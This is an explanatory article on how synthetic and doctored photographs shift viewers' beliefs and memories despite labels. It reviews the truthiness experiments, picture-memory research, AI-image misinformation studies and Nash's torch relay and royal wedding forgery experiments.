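# How photorealistic synthetic images shift belief even when viewers know they are synthetic

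## What pictures do to belief and memory

A photorealistic image looks as if a camera recorded it, whether or not one did. A synthetic image is one that software made or materially altered, and a deepfake is synthetic video, audio or imagery that appears to show someone saying or doing something they did not. People who know that a picture is fake often still judge the person, event or group in it partly by what it shows. Lawmakers, platforms and AI companies have often responded to photorealistic synthetic images with disclosure, reasoning that viewers who know a picture is fake will draw no conclusions from it. Psychologists have reasons to doubt this, some of them much older than AI image generators.

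In June 2025 Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian used a new tool from the AI image company Midjourney to turn a favourite photograph of himself as a boy in his mother's arms into a short clip. His mother died when he was young, and according to PetaPixel's *Reddit Founder Prompts Ethical Debate After Sharing Photo of His Mom* (2025) he has no video of the two of them together. In the clip she laughs and rocks him. "Damn, I wasn't ready for how this would feel," he wrote on X, adding that he had rewatched it 50 times. The post drew almost 30 million views, Tharin Pillay reported in Time's *‘The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative’* (2025).

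Ohanian knew the clip was synthetic because he had made it, but it still moved him. Its other effects on him are harder to tell. He also wrote "This is how she hugged me", but the clip is not evidence of how she hugged him, because software invented the movement from a single still. Several commenters warned that he would end up remembering the software's version, but nobody tested that. His strong feeling does not show that he believed something false, since people also cry at films.

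### Undetected, suspected and known fakes

Discussions of the dangers of fake pictures often fail to distinguish between viewers who mistake the fake for a photograph, viewers who suspect it is fake, and viewers who know it is.

Undetected fakes are ordinary deception. PsyPost, a psychology news site, summarised an analysis of Facebook comments under AI-generated pictures. Birthday wishes made up 1,980 of the comments, about 22%, and other commenters offered sympathy or congratulations to people who do not exist. (A birthday wish costs its writer nothing, so the count probably overstates how many had considered the question and decided that the person was real.)

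Careful viewers may usually suspect, rather than know, that an image is synthetic, because looking more closely does little to settle the question. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found no evidence that participants could reliably tell real faces from AI-generated ones by the face alone. Viewers therefore usually need a label, caption or correction to know whether an image is synthetic.

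"Knowing" also covers several things. A platform or an experimenter can tell a viewer that a picture is synthetic, but the viewer may miss the notice, or see it and not believe it. An experimenter controls only whether viewers are told, and has to measure whether they notice and believe it.

In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene, a picture of a crying child in a boat, clutching a puppy, spread on X, where some posts of it had millions of views. X users added a community note (a user-written correction shown under a post) saying the picture was probably AI-generated. Senator Mike Lee deleted his post. Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, kept hers up, Huo (2024) reported for NPR in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*. "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," Kremer wrote, and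 called the picture "emblematic" of what people were living through.

Kremer had evidently noticed the objection, but it is less clear whether she believed it, since not knowing where a picture came from is different from knowing that software made it. 404 Media, a technology news site, took the harsher view that some people who understood the picture was AI-generated simply did not care that the scene never happened. Viewers who doubt the label need a more credible one, but a better label would give no new information to viewers who accept it and still find the picture apt.

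In the experiment on faces, researchers put labels on both AI-generated and human-made faces and recorded participants' electrical brain activity. Labeled faces drew a stronger early response than unlabeled ones, with no clear difference between "AI" and "human" labels. This suggests that at that stage participants had noticed the label but not yet taken in what it said. When a label contradicted a face's true origin, participants' responses were more consistent with the label than with the truth.

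Something similar happened on X in May 2026, when an anonymous user passed off a real Monet as AI-generated. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that commenters who believed the claim picked apart the painting's composition and its "incoherent muddle" of greens, and that one wrote more than 700 words on its shortcomings.

The content of the notice also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how social media feeds credit AI content, distinguishes labels that describe how someone made a picture from labels that warn it could mislead. These are usually called origin labels and harm labels. Viewers can't tell from an origin label whether the event in the picture took place. In the Hurricane Helene picture, the child in the boat probably wasn't real, but the hurricane and the devastation were.

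### What can change in the viewer

A picture can affect a viewer in several ways, and a study that measures one effect is weak evidence about the others. It can change belief about the event shown, such as whether that child sat in that boat, or belief about a group, such as whether the storm's survivors generally went without rescue. A viewer can accept that the child never existed and still come away more certain that survivors went without rescue. Kremer's position is close to this, except that she presumably held the general belief before she saw the picture. A persistent problem with such anecdotes is that they rarely include what the person thought beforehand.

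Attitude is how favourably someone feels towards a person, group or institution, and it can stay the same while beliefs change. Huo mentions research in which fact checks of Donald Trump changed Americans' beliefs about individual facts but not their view of Trump. Another study found that fact checks did change how Australians felt about their politicians, so the separation is common enough to watch for but doesn't always occur.

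Action is what the viewer goes on to do, such as sharing, voting or donating. It is easy to count but hard to interpret. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown professor who studies online influence, told NPR that supporters share AI pictures of candidates to signal support, "almost like in a fandom kind of style". Someone who shares a picture for this reason may not believe it. Similarly, someone may delete a post out of embarrassment without having changed their mind.

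Memory is what the viewer retains afterwards, both the picture and any notice that came with it. Psychologists have long compared memory for pictures with memory for words.

### Remembering pictures

The picture superiority effect is the finding that people usually remember pictures better than words for the same things. In 1967 the psychologist Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures, for about six seconds each, and then tested them on pairs of one old and one new picture. *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (Standing, 1973) reports that they picked the old picture 98% of the time, compared with 90% for single words and 88% for short sentences. *Increasing word distinctiveness eliminates the picture superiority effect in recognition* (Ensor, Surprenant and Neath, 2018) gives slightly lower figures for the same results, 96.7% for pictures and 88.4% for words, but the gap is still about eight points.

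To find the limit of picture memory, Standing showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each, then asked them to pick the one they had seen from each of 160 pairs. They chose wrongly 27.2 times on average, so they were right about 83% of the time. A person guessing between two pictures is right half the time, so there should also be about 27.2 lucky right answers. Subtracting both the wrong answers and the lucky ones leaves 105.6 pairs, or 66%, so Standing estimated that the students retained about 6,600 of the 10,000 pictures.

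Standing used shorter lists to compare pictures with words. Two days after seeing 1,000 items, people retained an estimated 615 words, 770 ordinary photographs or 880 "vivid" ones, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth instead of just a dog. In another experiment, Standing asked people to write down whatever they could remember from 200 items, without prompts. They recalled about 52 pictures, which they had to describe in words, and about 25 printed words. People recognised words faster than pictures, though Standing thought that pictures might take longer to perceive.

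Researchers dispute why pictures have this advantage. The Canadian psychologist Allan Paivio proposed the theory of dual coding, in which people keep verbal and visual memories in separate stores and more easily retrieve an item stored in both. Someone who sees a drawing of a cat usually thinks "cat" as well, whereas someone who reads "cat" less often imagines one. In *Why are pictures easier to recall than words?*, Paivio, Rogers and Smythe had found in 1968 that people recalled pictures of objects better than the objects' names on the first two of four attempts. Paivio later found that the advantage disappeared when people formed an image of each word, as the theory implies.

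Ensor and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that pictures differ from one another more than printed words do. They showed 30 volunteers a mix of drawings and words, then tested how well they could tell old items from new ones. Their measure, d′, is zero for guessing and rises as people discriminate better. Plain black words scored 2.18, black-and-white drawings 2.96 and colour drawings 3.38. Words in assorted fonts, sizes and colours scored 2.97, about the same as the black-and-white drawings. *Challenging Dual-Coding Theory* raises a different problem for that theory, since people with aphantasia, who cannot call up mental images at will, also recalled pictures better than words. One of Standing's participants did not fit this pattern, though he is a single case. He was a mathematician with almost no visual imagery who remembered pictures no better than words once the lists passed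 about 100 items.

*Revisiting Snodgrass and Vanderwart in photograph form* describes the picture superiority effect, in which people remember pictures better than words, as highly robust from childhood to old age. But the effect does depend on the pictures. Gilman and Noyce (2025), in *What role does depth of processing play in the picture superiority effect?*, reported that in one replication people recalled some photographs less well than words, and that the advantage returned with photographs that other researchers had already tested for how easily people could name them. In Gilman and Noyce (2026), *Picture superiority not strongly sensitive to image type*, 55 students studied a mixture of photographs, drawings and words, then took a words-only recognition test. Accuracy was 63% for things they had seen as drawings, 62% for photographs and 51% for words.

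Photographs had no advantage over drawings in that test, but other recognition experiments have found one, so whether photorealism makes a synthetic picture more memorable is an open question. If photorealism has a particular effect, it may be on something other than memory. Ara Merjian, an art historian at New York University, told NPR that a comic-strip drawing of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump would not have caused the scandal that an AI picture of it did.

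The picture superiority effect concerns memory, not belief. Standing's students were not judging whether anything in the 10,000 photographs was true, and a person can remember a film scene in detail without believing it happened.

### From remembering to believing

Three further ideas from psychology connect what people see and remember with what they believe.

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives something or brings it to mind. People often take this ease as a sign of truth or familiarity. For example, a picture of a flood makes a claim about a flood easier to imagine, so the claim may feel truer. Fluency is a common explanation of the truthiness effect, in which people judge a claim true more often when it appears with a related picture that doesn't prove it. Fluency doesn't depend on viewers being mistaken about where the picture came from, so a label stating its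 origin would correct an error they may never have made.

Source monitoring is working out where a memory came from, such as an event, a film, a fake or one's own imagination. Ohanian might one day recall his mother rocking him and be unable to say whether he was remembering her or the clip. A label helps only if the viewer remembers it along with the picture. If people remember pictures better than words, they may well forget the label first, though this is an inference from the memory experiments, not a finding about labels. Pillay describes a study by the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus and the MIT Media Lab in which a single AI-edited visual affected people's memory of the original. Participants were highly confident in their false memories, and younger people were particularly susceptible. Pillay mentions no label or warning in that study, so it is more relevant to undetected fakes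 than to known ones.

The continued influence effect is the lasting effect of information on judgement after people have learned that it is false. It can occur without a failure of source monitoring, since a viewer may remember a warning that a confession video is a deepfake and still rely on the video. Asking viewers afterwards whether the video was fake helps to show whether they have forgotten the warning. If those who answer correctly still judge the person by the video, forgetting is a poor explanation.

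### How far a labelled picture should move a viewer

Some movement is reasonable, and an experimenter needs a standard for how much. Bayes' rule supplies one. In its odds form it reads:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid \text{event happened})}{P(\text{picture} \mid \text{event did not happen})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the picture is if the event happened than if it did not.

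Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that an event happened, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that a genuine photograph like this one would turn up with probability 0.8 if the event happened and 0.1 if it did not (because it was taken from a misleading angle, say, or is an old photograph with a new caption). The photograph is 8 times as likely if the event happened, so the odds become 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the viewer's belief rises to 67%.

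Now the viewer learns for certain that the picture is synthetic and that someone was equally likely to make it whether or not the event happened. The likelihood ratio is 1, so belief stays at 20%.

Few viewers are certain that a label is right, and the Monet episode shows that they shouldn't be. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the label is wrong and the picture is genuine, and that a synthetic picture like this has probability 0.1 whether or not the event happened. If the event happened, the probability of the picture is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. If it did not, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10. The ratio is 2.4, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.6, and belief rises from 20% to 37.5%. The results for other degrees of doubt follow.

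| Chance, in the viewer's eyes, that the picture is genuine | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the event (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 67% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 37.5% |
| 5% | 1.35 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 | 20% |

A viewer whose belief rises from 20% to 37.5% despite a label saying the picture is synthetic may be reasoning rationally, because they have reasonable doubt about the label. To show that a picture moves people irrationally, experimenters have to measure that doubt, or at least look separately at the viewers who say they are sure the picture is fake.

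Giving a known fake a likelihood ratio of 1 is an assumption. People make fakes about things already in the news, so a synthetic picture of a flooded town is somewhat more likely to appear when a town has flooded, which makes it weak evidence of a flood. A fake can also count slightly against the event it depicts, because someone with a genuine photograph has little need to fabricate one.

The standard is stricter for beliefs about groups, even with genuine photographs. A real picture of one member of a group is a sample of one, usually chosen for a reason, and it should barely change an estimate of what the group is like. A synthetic picture of a person who does not exist is not a sample. Bayes' rule applies to beliefs rather than feelings, so it can't be used to judge how sad Ohanian should have been.

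### Reading the size of an effect

Most experimenters ask viewers for a rating, perhaps on a scale of 1 to 7, rather than a probability, and scales differ from study to study. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. This gives a standardised effect size, written as *d* or in SD units. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, an effect of 0.2 is less than a third of a point. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that the average person who saw the picture scores higher than about 58% of those who did not. That share rises to 69% for an effect of 0.5 and 79% for 0.8.

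Ensor and colleagues report *d* = 0.65 for the overall advantage of pictures over words in their first experiment. Each volunteer saw both pictures and words, and the 0.65 is the average gap between the two divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. Dividing the same average gap by the ordinary spread of scores gives about 0.56.

An average effect also doesn't show how many viewers changed their beliefs. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations may mean that every viewer shifted a little, or that one in five shifted by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change. Doubt about labels would tend to produce the second pattern, since some viewers distrust labels and others believe them.

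## Trivia claims with photographs that prove nothing

Viewers may reasonably doubt a label, so it is hard to show that a labelled fake has shifted anyone's belief irrationally. Psychologists avoid this problem when they study the truthiness effect, in which a related picture makes people more likely to believe a claim. They use genuine photographs that are nonprobative, meaning that they give no evidence for or against the claim. The comedian Stephen Colbert used "truthiness" to mean what people feel in their gut to be true, without looking it up.

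### Celebrities, alive or dead

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed 92 students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, half fairly familiar and half obscure. Half of the names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, such as John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium with microphones and a flag. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for every name, and the others judged "This famous person is dead". Both groups had three seconds per name.

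Photographs made the students more likely to answer "true". Relative to how much it varied from person to person, the effect was about 0.23 for obscure names. For familiar names it was about 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. In a repeat with 48 Canadian students and new names, the effect was 0.54 for obscure names and 0.18 for familiar ones.

The same photographs raised belief in both the "alive" and the "dead" claims. A picture of Key at a podium might be very weak evidence that he is alive, but anything that makes "alive" more likely makes "dead" less likely by the same amount. If students had treated the photographs as evidence and reasoned correctly, the photographs could have raised belief in one group but not in both.

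The students had to choose between two answers, often about people they had never heard of. The experiment therefore measured which way they guessed, and leaning toward one answer is much weaker than firmly believing it.

### Response bias and accuracy

A response bias is a tendency to give one answer whatever the facts. Accuracy is how well a person's answers separate true claims from false ones. A photograph can change a person's response bias without changing their accuracy.

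In an invented example, people judge 40 true claims and 40 false ones. Without photographs, they answer "true" to 24 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones. With photographs, those numbers rise to 28 and 20.

| Invented example | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True claims judged "true" | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| False claims judged "true" | 16 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| All "true" answers | 40 of 80 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
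| Correct answers | 48 of 80 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Accuracy, d′ | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Bias, *c* | 0 | −0.26 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a standard way of separating accuracy from bias. If H is the share of true claims that people judge "true" and F is the share of false claims that they judge "true", then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

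Here *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0, higher shares positive and lower shares negative. A *c* of zero means no lean either way, and a negative *c* means a lean towards "true".

In the example, photographs raise accuracy on true claims exactly as much as they lower it on false ones. These effects cancel out overall because half the claims are true and half are false. Accuracy on the false claims falls from 60% to 50%, so someone whose feed consists mostly of false claims with pictures would get more of them wrong than they would without the pictures.

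### Words, and claims about macadamia nuts

Newman and colleagues tested whether this effect depends on people's trust in photographs in particular. They gave 54 students the obscure names again, with a photograph for some students and a few words for others. The words for Key were "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The words raised "true" answers about as much as the photographs did.

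The last experiment in the series tested general knowledge instead of celebrities. Seventy students judged claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". Half the claims came with a picture of their subject, such as macadamia nuts. The effect was about 0.38 for difficult claims, which people get right about half the time. For easy claims it was about 0.10 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. As with the familiar and obscure celebrities, photographs had a larger effect when people knew less.

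### When the effect vanishes or reverses

*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight later experiments showing how much a photograph's effect depends on the other items in the list. In the first three, each with just over 200 online participants, everyone saw some claims with a related photograph, some with an unrelated one (a pig beside a claim about shoelaces) and some with none. Related photographs shifted *c* by 0.16 towards "true", enough to move someone who would otherwise answer "true" half the time to about 56%. Unrelated photographs made no difference, and photographs had no consistent effect on d′.

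In a fourth experiment, 65 students rated 87 claims, all of them false, on a nine-point scale of confidence. Claims with related photographs averaged 5.25 and claims without averaged 5.06, so the photographs increased belief in false claims by about a fifth of a point.

In the next two experiments, each person saw either only related photographs or only unrelated ones, again on half of the claims. Related photographs again led to more "true" answers. Unrelated photographs now led to fewer, a difference of 0.10 on the same measure. The psychologists call this effect falsiness.

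In the final two experiments, with 301 people each, every participant saw only claims with related photographs, only claims with unrelated photographs, or only claims without photographs. Both effects disappeared. The estimate for related photographs was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.07, so an effect as large as the earlier ones is unlikely.

Newman and colleagues infer that people compare how easily they take in a claim with the ease they have come to expect from the other claims, so no claim feels unusually easy when every claim has a photograph. They also allow that people may instead notice photographs as a clue when only some claims have them. On either explanation, a social media feed that mixes bare text with illustrated posts resembles the experiments that found an effect, and a feed in which every post has a picture resembles those that did not.

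The results probably didn't come from anyone guessing the experimenters' purpose. The participants thought the study was about visual and verbal learning. People who notice why something feels easy also tend to correct for it, so participants who had guessed the purpose would have answered "true" less often.

### Ease or apparent evidence

There are two competing explanations for why these photographs make claims seem true. One is processing fluency, in which the picture makes the claim easier to imagine and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The other is an illusion of evidence. Most photographs record real events, and people expect speakers to say only what is relevant, so a viewer may assume that someone chose the photograph because it supports the claim.

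These explanations predict the same thing for most claims. Even the experiment with words doesn't settle which is right, since a description can also look like support offered by the experimenter.

*When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) tested claims for which the explanations predict different results. Each claim compared the future prices of two commodities, for example that in three months "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Roses". Earlier research suggests that people start with the subject of the sentence (shrimp) and then compare it with the other commodity (roses). A photograph of shrimp should make that sequence easier, and a photograph of roses should interrupt it. If belief depends on ease, the shrimp photograph should raise belief and the rose photograph should lower it. If people treat a photograph as evidence, either one should raise belief.

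Each of two experiments had about 600 online participants. Half judged claims about commodities that are easy to picture, and half judged claims about obscure ones such as betel and leghorn. The figures are the share of claims that people judged true.

| Commodities | Photograph of the first | No photograph | Photograph of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to picture, experiment 1 | 62% | 53% | 50% |
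| Hard to picture, experiment 2 | 58% | 51% | 52% |
| Easy to picture, experiment 1 | 54% | 54% | 46% |
| Easy to picture, experiment 2 | 54% | 52% | 47% |

A photograph of the first commodity raised belief only when that commodity was hard to picture without one, and a photograph of the second commodity lowered belief only when the first was already easy to picture. Both results fit the fluency explanation, in which a photograph affects belief to the extent that it changes how easy the claim feels.

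Zhang and colleagues' explanation, ease, fits these results better than apparent evidence does, although they inferred ease from the pattern of answers and did not measure it. If photographs served as apparent evidence, they could produce the same reversal by making a commodity seem important, so that people expected its price to rise more. But this effect should be larger for obscure commodities than for familiar ones, and photographs of the second commodity lowered belief most when the commodities were familiar. The claims were also about future prices, which nobody knows. Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016) reported that, in their first two experiments, photographs increased belief in positive claims about the future but had very little effect on negative ones.

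The dispute matters for synthetic images because it affects how a label might work. If pictures persuade by seeming to be evidence, a label saying that software made them removes that evidence. A label might still help if pictures instead persuade by making claims easier to process, because it could prompt viewers to notice the influence and correct for it. A direct test would put the same AI images beside trivia claims, with and without labels. Another would tell participants that a computer had picked the photographs at random, which should remove the apparent evidence but leave most of the ease of processing.

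### Separating the photograph from the judgement

The effect can persist after the photographs are removed. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) describes an experiment in which people judged trivia claims, half of them shown with photographs, and judged the same claims again 48 hours later without any photographs. The effect was about as large the second time. One weakness is that some participants may have repeated their earlier answers.

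*The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025), a master's thesis with six preregistered experiments and about 1,750 participants, avoids that weakness. In the usual one-phase procedure, people saw a claim, with or without a photograph, and judged it at once. In the two-phase procedure, they first saw the claims and photographs without judging whether the claims were true. In most of the experiments, they only said whether each claim came with a related photograph, an unrelated one or none. After a filler task of several minutes, they judged the claims without the photographs.

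King-Nyberg expected a larger effect from the two-phase procedure, because people can't easily discount a photograph that is no longer in front of them. Across five of the experiments, the effect was 0.29 with two phases and 0.21 with one, and the margins of error overlapped. A more detailed analysis of the merged data found a reliable but tiny difference. Photographs raised the chance of a "true" answer from 54% to 58% in one phase and from 75% to 80% in two. Nobody in the two-phase groups had judged the claims before, so repeating an earlier answer can't explain why the effect survived.

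The pooled figures leave out the fifth experiment, the only one with no significant effect. Its two-phase group saw the photographs without the claims, which is a different procedure, but its one-phase group did the standard task, and the effect was only 0.11. King-Nyberg attributes this to chance in a sample of 138. That may be right, but leaving out the weakest result makes the average effect look larger than it is.

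The photographs mattered much less than repetition. In the fourth experiment, people judged 73% of the claims they had seen once before to be true, compared with 56% of new claims. Photographs made a difference of about three percentage points.

Some photographs also reduced belief. In the one-phase procedure, fewer people accepted the true claim that Alberto Fujimori was president of Peru when they saw his photograph. Perhaps some of them saw a man of Japanese descent and took that as a reason for doubt. If so, they treated the photograph as evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it, which suggests that ease doesn't fully explain the effect of every picture.

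Response times give some support to the idea that photographs work by making claims feel easier to process. In King-Nyberg's model, the gap between claims with and without photographs is about six percentage points for answers given after two seconds and two points after ten. But people also need time to look at a photograph, so response times are a poor measure of how easy a claim felt.

Other psychologists have tested for the effect and not found it. Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, tested 98 people online, and photographs did not make them more likely to answer "true", either immediately or after 48 hours. The sample was small, because King-Nyberg calculated that the one-phase procedure needs about 255 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, by Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, misleading information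 distorted people's answers as usual, but photographs did not increase "true" responses.

Studies also disagree on whether pictures make corrections more effective. Pulm and colleagues found that people became better at telling true claims from false ones when feedback on their answers came with a photograph. Whitehead, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words*, found that nonprobative pictures did not make corrections of misinformation more effective.

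### AI images under false headlines

The photographs in Newman and colleagues' experiments proved nothing, but synthetic news pictures usually appear to show what the headline describes. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) took 20 photorealistic images from a Midjourney forum on Reddit and wrote a matching false headline for each. They added 20 genuine news photographs with true headlines and recruited 212 American adults.

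The images had no labels, so participants did not know which ones were synthetic, though they could suspect. They first rated how realistic each image was, from "definitely fake" to "definitely real", and how strongly it supported its headline. Later they rated their belief in the headlines. All the scales ran from 0 to 10. Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of support.

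The realism scale measured whether people thought the picture was genuine, so part of this result is people giving less weight to pictures they thought were fake, which is rational under Bayes' rule. The result is also a correlation, and an outlandish scene could make both the image look fake and its headline look false. Every headline had an image, so the experiment can't show how much people would have believed the headlines without one.

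Participants read each headline again, without its image, beside a notice saying whether it was true or false. After these corrections, average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and neither realism nor evidence strength predicted how much belief remained. A week later, neither predicted how well participants remembered the corrections.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers asked people to rate the headlines using the information they had just received, which tests whether they remembered the notice as much as whether it convinced them. The analysis also held initial belief constant, although a realistic image would affect later belief mainly by raising initial belief. Each extra point of initial belief went with about 0.17 points more belief after the correction. An image that seemed five points more realistic would go with about 1.8 points more belief at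 first, and therefore about 0.3 points more after the correction.

Participants also learned from the notices only that a headline was false, not that software had made the picture, so the experiment is better evidence about harm labels than about origin labels.

Looking more closely at the images may slightly reduce belief in false headlines. A separate group of 150 people, who rated the headlines without first rating the images, believed the false ones slightly more (4.41 against 4.14). Belief in the true headlines was almost the same in both groups.

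### Seeing an AI image twice

Repetition affected belief far more than photographs did in King-Nyberg's experiments, and it also makes images themselves more credible. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, showed people a mixture of genuine and AI-generated images, then asked them to rate the credibility of those images and some new ones. People found the repeated images more credible, whether or not they were genuine, and the effect was similar across many kinds of image. The study was a registered report, in which the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data, so the result is less likely to be a chance finding from many analyses.

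According to Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, participants had to judge whether each image showed a real object or event, so they did not know which images were synthetic. The university also reports that repetition had a stronger effect on sceptical participants, who generally rated images as less credible.

Seeing an image again gives viewers no reason to think it is real if they know it is synthetic. The risk is that they see it once with a label and again without one, after they have forgotten the label. News reports and fact checks that reprint a fake picture make people see it more often.

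## Doctored photographs of real events, with and without a disclaimer

The photographs beside the trivia claims were genuine. A doctored photograph of a real event is a harder test because it shows something false about an event that viewers may remember. In the best-known early studies, psychologists let viewers assume that such pictures were genuine. Robert Nash, a psychologist at Aston University, later told some viewers that the picture was fake.

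### Forgeries that viewers took as genuine

In 2002 Kimberley Wade and three other psychologists collected childhood photographs of 20 young adults from their relatives and pasted each person, as a child, into a picture of a hot air balloon. The relatives had confirmed that none of the 20 had ever taken a balloon ride. Over one to two weeks an interviewer asked each person three times about the ride and about three genuine events, and helped those who remembered nothing to picture the scene. By the last interview four people had described clear memories of the ride and six partial ones. Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the study in *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, and nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the fake event.

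The photograph was only part of the cause, because the interviewer also encouraged people to imagine the ride, and no group imagined it without a photograph. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an implanted memory. According to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, one team re-examined a study that used a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall and concluded that none of the study's participants had formed a fully false memory.

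In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) studied memories of public rather than private events. They showed 299 people original or doctored photographs of two protests, the 1989 protest in Beijing's Tiananmen Square and a 2003 anti-war demonstration in Rome (UC Irvine, *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos*, 2007). The doctored Beijing picture showed a crowd of onlookers beside the man facing the tanks, and the doctored Rome picture showed riot police and a menacing, masked protester (Live Science, *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*). People who saw the doctored Beijing picture estimated that more people took part. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture remembered more violence, damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join future protests.

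*False memories of fabricated political events* (Frenda, Knowles and colleagues, 2013) had a far larger sample of 5,269 readers of the online magazine Slate. Each reader saw three real news events and one of five fabricated ones, all with captions and photographs, and said whether they remembered each event. Half remembered the fabricated event, and 27% remembered seeing it at the time. The share who remembered the fabricated event ranged from 31% for President George W. Bush entertaining a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina to 68% for a Hillary Clinton advertisement attacking Barack Obama. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to remember the Bush event, and conservatives were more likely to remember seeing Obama shake hands with the president of Iran.

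The captions probably caused much of the effect. One photograph, of Dick Cheney looking angrily at John Edwards in a 2004 debate, was genuine, yet 65% of readers remembered the false exchange described in its caption. No group read the captions without photographs, so the study can't show how much the pictures added.

After readers had answered, Frenda and colleagues gave them a generic warning that one of the four events was false and asked them to pick it out. Only 53% of those who had remembered the fabricated event chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

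### A torch relay with invented protesters

Sacchi and colleagues had proposed that doctored photographs work because they look authentic, so people don't reject them at once. Nash (2018), in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, tested this by making the forgery obvious, which he expected to weaken the effect without removing it.

In 2013 he recruited 203 British adults for a study of "memory for public events" and showed each one of three pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. One group saw a genuine photograph of a runner carrying the torch past cheering crowds. A second group saw a version in which a graphic artist had put anti-Olympic placards in the crowd, added many riot police and changed the runner's expression from jubilant to worried. The third group saw the same forgery with a prominent box in the corner that read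 "Note: This image has been Photoshopped".

Participants wrote down what event they thought the picture showed, then saw it again with a caption naming the relay. Nash then removed the picture and asked them to answer from memory. His main question was how many of every thousand people lining the streets had come to protest rather than support the relay. The actual relay passed with minimal disruption.

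The median answer was 5 for the genuine photograph, 35 for the unlabelled forgery and 10 for the labelled one. A few very high estimates distorted the averages, so Nash compared the groups with tests that don't assume a bell curve. Both forgery groups differed reliably from the group that saw the genuine photograph, but not from each other. Both also thought the relay had gone less smoothly and the police had controlled the crowds less successfully. Answers to the other six questions, including those on violence, damage and arrests, did not differ reliably between groups.

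Some participants may have missed the disclaimer box, but inattention explains only part of the labelled forgery's effect. In a small pilot study, 27 of 32 volunteers (84%) could repeat the gist of the box. If the other 16% had reacted as if there were no box, and everyone who read it had ignored the forgery completely, the labelled forgery would have had an effect of about 0.12, compared with 0.82 for the unlabelled one. Its actual effect was 0.48.

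Misunderstanding is harder to rule out, because Nash didn't ask participants whether they believed the note or what they thought it meant. He pointed out that they might have taken "Photoshopped" to refer to something irrelevant, such as the colouring. Someone who read it that way could reasonably go on treating the protesters as real.

### A royal wedding with bad forgeries

To deal with this, Nash used deliberately poor editing in place of the note. The event was now the 2011 wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton, and the genuine photograph showed the couple driving past cheering crowds. The artist made two forgeries, one convincing and one bad, both with anti-monarchy protesters and extra police added. In the bad one, some objects were the wrong size or colour, others were coarsely pixelated, and a police motorcycle had no front wheel.

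Nash told 60 other volunteers that every picture was doctored, then asked them to rate how convincing the pictures were out of 7. The genuine photograph scored 5.90, the good forgery 4.55 and the bad one 2.55. For his third experiment, he had the artist put mismatched coloured edges around several of the pasted details. The bad forgery then scored 2.10 and the good one 5.90.

The second experiment had 174 participants and the third had 217. Nash told neither group whether the pictures were authentic, so the experiments tested people who could see for themselves that a picture was fake, rather than people who were told by a label.

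In the third experiment, Nash also disguised the aim, because participants might have been giving the answers they thought he wanted. He told them that the study was about monarchy and patriotism, and he mixed in five questions about policing so that anyone who doubted the cover story would probably suspect a study of attitudes to the police. At the end he asked everyone to guess the aim. About 53% repeated the cover story, 36% mentioned policing or security, and five people (2.3%) came close to the real aim. Nash excluded those five from the analysis.

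| Estimated protesters per 1,000 spectators: median (average) | Genuine photograph | Convincing forgery | Labelled or obvious forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay, experiment 1 | 5 (33) | 35 (68) | 10 (59) |
| Royal wedding, experiment 2 | 3 (17) | 11 (62) | 10 (46) |
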